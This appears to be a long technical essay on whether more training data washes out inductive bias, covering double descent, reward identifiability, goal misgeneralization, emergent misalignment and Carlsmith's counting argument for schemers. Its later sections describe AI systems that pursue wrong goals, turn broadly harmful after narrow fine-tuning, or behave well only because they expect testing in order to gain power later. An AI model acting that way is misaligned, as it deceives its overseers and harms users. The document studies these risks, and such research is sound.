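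The first step of his argument is hard to dispute. If two models have zero training error, their fit to the training data can't explain why one does better on new data. But his argument is about growing the model while the data stay the same, whereas the objection is about growing the data. As one reader pointed out in reply, inductive bias should matter less as datasets get larger at a fixed model size, and more as models get larger at a fixed dataset size. The table of free directions is consistent with both claims. So double descent refutes the claim that scale as such makes inductive bias irrelevant, but not the claim that more data would do so if models stopped growing and the new examples were varied enough.

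Another reply was that double descent only appears if training runs far too long. Practitioners often stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving, and the reader said performance then improves steadily with size. Later work largely supports this. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that early stopping makes double descent less pronounced and that the effect is most prominent when labels are noisy. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that one should no longer expect the effect under appropriate regularization. They suggest this may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale generally don't find it.

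This weakens double descent as evidence about ordinary training, but it doesn't show that inductive bias is unimportant there. Early stopping is part of the inductive bias, since it keeps weights near their starting values in directions where the data provide only a weak signal. Hubinger makes a similar point about short training runs, in which the data have not yet moved the model far. The reader who raised early stopping thought that greater flexibility and better inductive bias both improve performance smoothly across all model sizes, with no sharp change from one to the other. That seems more plausible, and inductive bias would still have a large role.

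Another objection was that "simple" can mean either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description, and a function can be one without the other. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but isn't smooth. Penalizing squared weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description. Storing the weights at lower precision shortens the description but doesn't make the model smoother. Hubinger cares about double descent partly because he thinks networks that carry out their own internal search are simple in the sense of having a short description. Even if gradient descent favours smooth functions, it may not favour these networks. The polynomial example doesn't settle this, since it shows only that larger models find fits with smaller coefficients.

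### Soft inductive biases

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent is neither new nor peculiar to neural networks, and traces it back to at least 1989. His explanation is what he calls a soft inductive bias, which is a preference among solutions that fit equally well. It differs from a hard restriction because it rules nothing out. His main illustration is a high-degree polynomial with the loss

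data fit + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. Higher powers cost more, so the model uses them only when the data require it. Wilson fitted polynomials to three problems of varying complexity, with different amounts of data. A 15th-degree polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial in every case.

The strength of the preference still matters where the data don't determine the prediction. Suppose a penalty of this form is used only to choose among cubics that fit the points at 0, 1 and 2 perfectly. The prediction at x = 3 is then about 2.54 if γ = 2 and 2.94 if γ = 10. It approaches the straight line's prediction of 3 as γ increases. For any given γ, more examples at 0, 1 or 2 would not change the prediction.

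A soft bias gives way to evidence. Wilson describes models with a built-in preference for rotational symmetry. When the symmetry was exact, they became almost perfectly symmetric after very little data, and when it was only approximate, they clearly outperformed models that required exact symmetry. The washing-out objection holds here because the training data were enough to determine whether the symmetry was exact.

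He also gives a bound that shows how much data it takes to overcome a bias. Let P(h) be the probability that some prior, chosen before seeing the data, gives to a function h. For errors between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2n)]

Suppose P(h) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and δ is 5%. If h fits every training example, the bound on its true error is about 7% after 231,000 examples and 0.34% after 100 million. This supports the washing-out objection, and the bound doesn't require identifiability. But "true error" here means the average error over the training distribution. For example, if the inputs are only ever 0, 1 and 2, the line y = x and the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both have a true error of zero.

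Wilson agrees with Hubinger that larger networks often have stronger inductive biases. He reports that, after training, larger models can take less memory to store than smaller ones, and cites research in which larger language models were more strongly biased toward sequences with short descriptions. Both findings concern compression, so they are relevant to the sense of "simple" that Hubinger needs. But a compressed copy that matches a network's accuracy on the training distribution might behave differently on other inputs, so its size may not measure the simplicity of everything the network does.

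Wilson attributes much of the inductive bias to volume, meaning that in a large network, the weight settings that fit the data and generalize well may vastly outnumber those that fit it but generalize badly. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low loss, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. If this explanation is right, gradient descent contributes less to the bias than the way the architecture maps weights to functions.

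### Does gradient descent sample functions as a Bayesian would?

If volume is what matters, trained networks should resemble draws from a Bayesian posterior, as they do in the linear case. Theory only partly supports this. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent with a constant step size approaches an optimum and then fluctuates around it, and that with suitable settings these fluctuations approximate a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match would follow if the random variation between batches were constant and equally strong in every direction. In linear regression it isn't, because each batch moves the weights only along the inputs it contains. The noise therefore never moves the weights in the free directions, where only random starting weights can produce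 a spread.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea directly. They took P(f) to be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. For data without noise, the Bayesian posterior is then

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data) if f fits every training example, and 0 otherwise

Data can only eliminate functions here, so the posterior odds between any two surviving functions equal their prior odds. The researchers compared this posterior with the share of training runs that ended at each function.

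In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned from 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers defined a function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions fitted the training data. They trained the network a million times and drew a million samples from an approximate posterior for a very wide network. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior.

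As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, gradient descent and Bayesian inference both concentrated on fewer functions with fewer errors, and the probabilities they gave those functions agreed more closely. More data therefore made gradient descent resemble Bayesian inference with a strong prior more closely, but did not make the prior irrelevant.

The agreement weakened when the researchers gave 20% of the training images random labels. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training runs, and the trained networks' average error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior. With a different optimizer and loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues regard such effects as second-order, and they are small compared with the difference between a good function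 and a random one. But they could determine which of two good functions a network learns.

All the test images also came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment didn't test whether the match holds on unusual inputs. It may not, since Izmailov and colleagues found that a Bayesian average and a single best-fit network differed sharply on corrupted images. Weight decay alone can break the match. In the example with input (1, 1), it sets the difference between the weights to zero, while the posterior gives that difference a variance of 2.

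In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the prior to test whether it causes good generalization or merely accompanies it. They used functions that map seven binary inputs to one binary output. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which left 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data. In networks with a certain smooth activation function, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. The networks with the weaker preference also fitted the training data perfectly, but they generalized much worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. A learner with no preference did no better than chance.

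Even a slightly weaker preference for simple functions matters because there are so many complex ones. The number of functions whose shortest description takes K bits grows like 2ᴷ. If the prior probability of each one falls like 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If it falls only like 2^(−0.9K), the total doubles with every 10 extra bits, so functions 100 bits more complex get about 1,000 times as much. In the networks with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

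The same paper approximates the effect of m random training examples, averaged over training sets, as

P(f | data) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the share of inputs that f gets wrong. A function that is wrong on 1% of inputs survives 1,000 examples about once in 23,000 times. A function with ε = 0 on the training distribution always survives, whatever it does on other inputs.

Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution also raised the error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that the result extends beyond the toy problem. But Mingard and colleagues think that the optimizer adds useful biases beyond those of the prior over random networks, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from the optimizer's biases.

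### The order of training

In the two-weight model, the order of the data can also change what gradient descent learns. Starting at (0, 0) and training first on input (1, 1) with output 2 gives (1, 1). If the model then trains only on input (1, 0) with output 2, its prediction is 1, so training adds 1 to the first weight and ends at (2, 1). The model now predicts 3 on the first example, which it previously got right. In the opposite order, the first stage gives (2, 0), which already fits the other example, so the second stage changes nothing. Training on both examples together also gives (2, 0).

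Even if gradient descent sampled perfectly from a posterior within each training stage, a sequence of stages might not. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues started from random weights and used one dataset, so they don't test this. Developers train language models in stages, and the weights keep their pretrained values in directions that the fine-tuning data don't affect. This fits the finding by Yang and Park that pretraining seeds usually mattered much more than fine-tuning seeds.

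### Are language models in this regime?

During pretraining, language models often have more data than weights. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 tokens per weight. Alibaba reports that it trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The largest has 235 billion weights, which makes about 150 tokens per weight. Wilson notes that large language models are often not overparameterized. They also usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so they don't reach zero training error on it. Pretraining therefore probably doesn't go past the interpolation threshold, and Hubinger's argument from double descent is about training that does.

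This supports the washing-out objection. If every token were a generic example in a linear model, the data would leave no direction free. Pretraining text is extremely varied, so it constrains a model's behaviour on far more kinds of input than MNIST or MNLI could. Inductive bias probably has much less influence on how such a model continues an ordinary news story than on how a small classifier labels a pixelated photo.

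But tokens are not generic examples. Many repeat patterns that the model has already learned, and tokens that don't bear on a question leave it open no matter how many there are. The ratio of tokens to weights also doesn't account for near-ties. If only a few documents reveal a difference between two solutions, the signal is weak, and one pass through the data may end before gradient descent has acted on it.

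The later stages look much more like the overparameterized case. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned has about 110 million weights, and MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, or roughly one for every 280 weights. Alibaba reports using 3,995 problems for the stage of Qwen3's training that taught reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A model can attempt each problem many times, but if the only feedback is pass or fail, a million attempts supply at most a million bits about which behaviour earns the reward, while the model has 235 billion weights.

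A few examples can still change a model's behaviour on many inputs, because each weight affects many outputs. When the two-weight model started from (0, 0), the single example at (1, 1) also changed its prediction at (1, 0) from 0 to 1. How far such a correction spreads, and to which inputs, depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training method.

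## Can training data settle which goal a system has learned?

Training data can distinguish between possible goals only if they lead to different behaviour in the situations that training covers. Theorists usually describe a goal as a reward function, and they have worked out which reward functions various kinds of data can never tell apart. Some differences between these functions are harmless, but others affect behaviour once the situation changes.

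### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Suppose an agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each transition, where s is the state the agent leaves, a is its action and s′ is the state it reaches. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a rate γ between 0 and 1:

return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

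A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Now choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with Φ = 0 wherever the task ends, and add this to every reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. It leaves the best behaviour unchanged because almost all the added terms cancel. The step into s₁ adds γΦ(s₁) to the return, and the step out of s₁, discounted by an extra γ, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the starting state and is the same whatever the agent does.

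For example, an agent at the entrance of a building can leave at once for a reward of 5, or walk to the hall for a reward of 0 and then collect a reward of 10 there. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 2 at the entrance and 20 in the hall.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Walk to the hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
| Wait in the hall for one step | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 |
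| Collect the prize | 10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Return from leaving | 5 | 3 |
| Return from walking and collecting | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7 |

Under the shaped rewards, the agent still walks to the hall and collects the prize, although the rewards look like a different goal because they strongly favor reaching the hall and penalize collecting the prize. Walking and collecting still earns 4 more than leaving. Once in the hall, the agent loses 10 by collecting the prize but would lose 20 in total by waiting forever.

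Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than shaping or multiplying them all by a positive number may make a different policy optimal.

Shaping a reward can even be equivalent to changing the starting point for learning. Some learners keep a running estimate of each action's value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner, if its initial estimates include Φ, makes the same updates throughout as one that receives the shaping rewards.

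The cancellation depends on γ. Suppose the agent becomes much more impatient, with a discount rate of 0.4, while the numbers in the table stay the same. With the original rewards, it leaves at once, because the prize is worth only 4. With the shaped rewards, it walks to the hall and waits there forever, because waiting gives a total reward of about −3.3 and collecting still gives −10. So two reward functions that produce the same behavior at one discount rate can produce completely different behavior at another.

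### What each kind of data leaves open

Developers often infer a reward function from demonstrations or from people's comparisons of different behaviours, rather than writing it by hand, and then train a system to maximize it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for several kinds of data, what would remain uncertain about the true reward even with an infinite amount. The table gives some of their results for a fixed environment.

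| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| The choices of an agent that takes better actions more often, by a known formula | Potential shaping; moving reward between possible outcomes of an action while its average stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons of short or long stretches of behaviour | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
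| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of behaviour | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards for transitions that the agent can't reach |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments more; rewards for transitions that cannot happen |

Noisy comparisons turn out to reveal more than error-free ones. In the usual model, the probability that someone prefers course 2 to course 1 is

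1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₂ − G₁)))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and β measures the person's reliability. If β is 1 and people prefer course 2 about 73% of the time, its return must be higher by 1. A judge who never errs would reveal only that it is higher. However, this relies on the formula being exactly right and on people judging each pair many times. Skalse and colleagues point out that real human judgments are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

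Much of the remaining ambiguity about the reward function is harmless in the environment that produced the data. If every reward function that fits the data has the same optimal policy there, it doesn't matter which one an algorithm picks. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they studied are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is error-free comparisons, which give only a ranking and so don't determine whether a gamble is worth taking.

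A small change in the environment can remove this guarantee. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 3 and a gamble that leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Reward function 1 gives 4 for A and 0 for B, while reward function 2 gives 2 for each. The gamble is worth 2 on average under both functions, so the sure reward is optimal either way, and no record of the agent's choices can distinguish them. If the chance of A rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 3.6 on average under the first function and still 2 under the second, so it is optimal only under the first.

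The second function could instead have given 1,249.5 for A and −1,245.5 for B. The original gamble would still be worth 2, but the new one would be worth 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any average value we choose, some reward function that was equivalent before the change gives the action that value afterward. The result covers any data computed from the long-run value of actions, including demonstrations. It assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action. Comparisons of individual outcomes would distinguish the two functions, because they would show whether people prefer A to B.

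If the new environment contains mostly states that were unreachable in the old one, even comparisons do not help. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the learned reward will then depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

### Recovering a reward from several environments

Observing behaviour in different environments can resolve much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward. Representational unidentifiability arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, never changes behaviour in any environment. This is as harmless as measuring money in cents instead of dollars. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but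 to different behaviour in some other environment.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Its only reward may be at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that it passes on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y is rewarding too, and the distances give a rough estimate of how the two rewards compare.

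An experimenter who can create any environment on a fixed set of states needs only a few environments to estimate the agent's rewards closely. In each round, the experimenter uses one environment to make the agent choose between many pairs of states, and keeps the preferred state from each pair. With 100 states, it takes seven rounds to find the best state and another seven to find the worst. The experimenter then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Seven more rounds locate every reward to within 1% of the range. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

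This result has demanding conditions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, its reward must stay the same and depend only on the state, and the experimenter must see its whole policy and be free to choose any transitions. The reward also can't be constant, because every policy would then be optimal. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an error of more than 5, when the largest reward was 10.

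Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that gets a bonus for randomness in its choices. Such an agent takes every action with some positive probability, so its behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another. A single environment still isn't enough. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find, but the probabilities of the four actions in a state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. For any function v that gives a value to each state, this reward function fits the policy π exactly:

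f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

Here λ is the weight of the randomness bonus, and the 10 values of v account for the 10 missing numbers.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward function but different discount rates or transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, as long as the two environments are "value-distinguishing". Environments are value-distinguishing if a change in future values in one cannot have the same effect as a change in future values in the other, except when at least one of the changes is the same for every state. The impatient agent in the building illustrates this, since its behaviour distinguishes the original rewards from the shaped ones.

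The condition excludes environments that differ only superficially. Even environments that satisfy it can be so similar that small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows λ, that both agents optimize in this way, and that every action in every state occurs infinitely often.

These theorems mainly concern the observer's prior, since they describe someone trying to work out an agent's reward. But the same requirement applies to training. If two goals score the same in every training environment, adding more such environments can't favour either.

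### Separating an agent's goals from its errors

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally. Without an assumption like this, even observing the agent in unlimited environments may not reveal its goal. For example, a chess player who loses every game might be trying to win but playing badly, or might be losing on purpose.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R), and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy.

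Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate such planners, even though they seem absurdly contrived. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p applied to −R gives exactly the same policy as p applied to R. Describing the reversed pair takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity hardly favours one pair over the other, although the two have opposite goals.

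Some absurd pairs are even simpler than the sensible one. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so its description can't be much shorter than the policy's own. The pair whose planner ignores rewards is close to this minimum because it contains little more than the policy. The sensible pair is longer because it has to describe the agent's goals and its particular biases separately. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since description length depends on the language used, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest.

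Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the agent's goals or planning that observation can't supply. People make them constantly, for example when they assume a chess player wants to win. Researchers also make one when they attribute a goal to a trained network, because they assume the network aims at whatever it does competently.

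### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so they vary widely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the networks generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

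Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. In every training level, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the likelihood ratio between the two goals was 1.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that just moved or jumped to the right at random picked it up in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it was less likely to get stuck or die. In one level, they found it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

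The training levels varied in everything except where the coin was, so their variety didn't prevent this. Langosco and colleagues also got the same behaviour from several random seeds, unlike the image classifiers and copies of BERT, whose results on unusual inputs depended on the seed. The network's inductive bias favoured going right strongly enough that the seed hardly mattered. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn a substitute goal if it relies on simpler features or provides more frequent reward than the intended one.

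But when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the networks were much more likely to go for it, and more randomization helped further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000 informative levels. This is good evidence for the washing-out objection when training includes situations that distinguish the goals. It also agrees with the earlier rule for near-ties, in which the frequency of such situations matters far more than the initial odds.

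Armstrong and colleagues separated the two goals with much less. Their program compared the training data with unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. A person then supplied one bit of information by choosing between two pictures. The agent trained with the chosen reward for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, after which it picked up the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version without the human choice, which maximized the average of the two rewards, reached 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary and they tried it on only one game, so it is unclear how well it would work when the candidates are less obvious. Someone also has to know that the new levels exist and get images from them.

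### Evidence that is present but too weak

The original CoinRun training levels contained no evidence to distinguish the two goals. In other experiments, the training data did contain such evidence, but the agents still learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go there. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner, going to the corner no longer always worked, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

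*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case. An agent on a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so it learned to collect shields. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting them after all the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The paper notes that the training data contained enough information to tell that shields have no value in themselves. The problem disappeared when training episodes lasted 100 steps, which included periods without monsters.

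So an agent can end up with the wrong goal even if the goals aren't exactly tied. Under the Bayesian rule for near-ties, enough training on the 25-step episodes should eventually correct the error. The experiment can't confirm this, because it changed the kind of experience rather than the amount. The prediction may also fail for agents that learn by acting, because their behaviour affects what they experience next. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned its reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. It became good at chopping before it had experienced a shortage, cut down nearly all the trees, and learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and no recovery was possible.

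### Is "goal" the right description?

Shah and colleagues use a deliberately weak definition, under which a system has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there can be viewed as performing a task well, even if it has no internal representation of the goal or desire to achieve it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could also perform the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little further training.

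Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical test that compares how probable a system's path would be for an agent pursuing some reward and for a "device" following arbitrary rules. On a small grid, a path to the goal's former location had a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent. The probability was about 7% for a path from a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The test needs a prior over possible goals, which they say is hard to define, and they say the computation becomes intractable in large environments. The test also runs into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, since the choice between "agent" and "device" depends on assumptions about how agents plan.

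One of the CoinRun experiments suggests that it may be wrong to describe even a simple network as having a single goal. The networks had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though this took it past the point where the critic's estimate was highest. The actor had learned to go right while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, although they had been trained together on the same levels.

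Other cases look more like habits than goals. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. "Ask, then answer" is enough to describe this pattern and seems more natural than the other possible description, a goal of asking at least one question.

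The argument about ties applies to any two patterns of behaviour that earn the same reward throughout training, whether or not "goal" is the right word for them. But the word matters a great deal for predicting what a system will do in a new situation. If the CoinRun agent had a goal of reaching the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. A habit of moving right predicts what it actually did.

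### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

For language models, the nearest equivalent of the relocated coin is a question on a subject that fine-tuning never covered. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect, in which bad behaviour extends to topics far outside the training data, from the better-known finding that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The paper cites work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who found the effect across model families, sizes and training methods, even when fine-tuning could change a model only through a single rank-1 adapter, an extremely small addition to its weights.

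At least two solutions fit such fine-tuning data equally well. The narrow one is to behave badly only on the subject of the examples, and the broad one is to behave badly in general. But training often produces something close to the broad one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues have argued that the narrow solution is harder to learn.

A two-weight model shows how that could happen. Let g be a weight that affects behaviour on every subject and m a weight that affects only medical questions, and suppose that

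harmfulness on medical questions = 3g + m

harmfulness on other questions = 3g

The factor of 3 on the general weight g represents how easy pretraining has made it to increase general harmfulness. Both g and the medical-only weight m start at zero, and fine-tuning on medical questions raises harmfulness on those questions, 3g + m, to 1. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that fits the data, giving g = 0.3 and m = 0.1. Harmfulness on other questions, 3g, is then 0.9, though no training example covered them. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1, fits just as well but requires a change about three times as large. If the factor of 3 applied to m instead, harmfulness on other questions would be only 0.1. If the data also included harmless answers on other subjects, only the narrow solution would fit.

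Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternatives to the broad solution in real models by repeating one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data about as well as the rest and behaved better on other questions. This is some evidence that the broad solution is easier to reach, at least for that dataset. A narrow solution may still exist, because changing the schedule is only one way to search for it.

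They also found that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Part of the variation in misalignment across questions was therefore predictable from the earlier training. This fits the idea that pretraining acts as a prior for fine-tuning, as in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, where models used the easier of two tied features.

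However, models may also learn things besides the narrow or broad solution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because their answers differed in length from those in the harmful examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths but kept the content, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. One interpretation is that length correlated with harmfulness in the data, and the models had partly learned to respond to length. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work suggested, and that evidence for a stable internal signature of it is limited.

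The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured amount of misalignment shifts substantially when researchers score identical answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. According to the paper, researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalizes so broadly. The experiments so far support the claim that fine-tuning data can leave a model's wider behaviour undetermined, but they don't support any particular account of what then determines it.

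### Post-training as a choice among characters

One such account is Anthropic's *persona selection model*. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue human text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by promoting some responses and suppressing others. According to Anthropic, the assistant is still rooted in the human-like characters from pretraining. *The persona selection model*, a longer post on the idea, describes post-training as eliciting and refining one particular character.

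A natural Bayesian interpretation is that pretraining supplies a prior over characters and post-training supplies evidence about which one is speaking. Suppose pretraining makes a careless programmer 99 times as probable as a malicious one, but a malicious programmer is three times as likely to write each of the insecure programs in a dataset. After ten programs, the malicious character is about 600 times as probable as the careless one. The evidence has outweighed the prior, and the model now behaves maliciously on other subjects too.

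Now add a third character, who is malicious about code and kind about everything else. This character is exactly as likely as the thoroughly malicious one to write each program. If pretraining text made the thoroughly malicious character 100 times as probable, the odds would still be 100 to one after a million programs. On this account, models generalize broadly because human writing contains many more people who are bad in general than people who are bad only when writing code. (The numbers only illustrate the logic and don't estimate anything.)

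The post recommends adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. In Bayesian terms, this would improve the prior, which makes sense if later data can't distinguish between the remaining characters.

The post cites evidence for its account from models' behaviour, how they generalize and studies of their internal workings. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier activations predict later misalignment. This also fits the account, but it would fit equally well if pretraining had made some features easier to use than others, without anything resembling a character. The post leaves open how complete its account is, particularly whether a system could have sources of agency outside the assistant character.

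That question becomes more pressing as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than resemblance to any human character. *The persona selection model* lists how persona-like models remain under this training as an open problem. One reader replied that in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, this kind of training starts to have a significant effect as it overtakes pretraining in computing power used. Even if the persona account stays accurate, post-training can select between characters only if they behave differently during it, so a character that behaves well only because it expects to be tested would pass just as an honest one would.

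## Does the washing-out objection defeat arguments from inductive bias about AI goals?

The washing-out objection defeats an argument from inductive bias only if training rewards the intended goal more than its rivals. The best-known argument of this kind concerns rivals that earn the same reward, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to it. That argument still has serious problems of its own.

### The counting argument

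In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith asks whether ordinary training might produce a schemer, which he defines as an AI that performs well in training largely as a strategy for getting power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer's goal extends beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that a single reward covers.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The counting argument then goes as follows:

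1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. It could want gold coins in this episode, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because earning a high reward now may help it to pursue any of these later.
3. So more of the possible high-reward models are schemers.
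4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect gradient descent to select a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals. It may not be, for instance if training keeps changing the model's goal even while the model does what training rewards.

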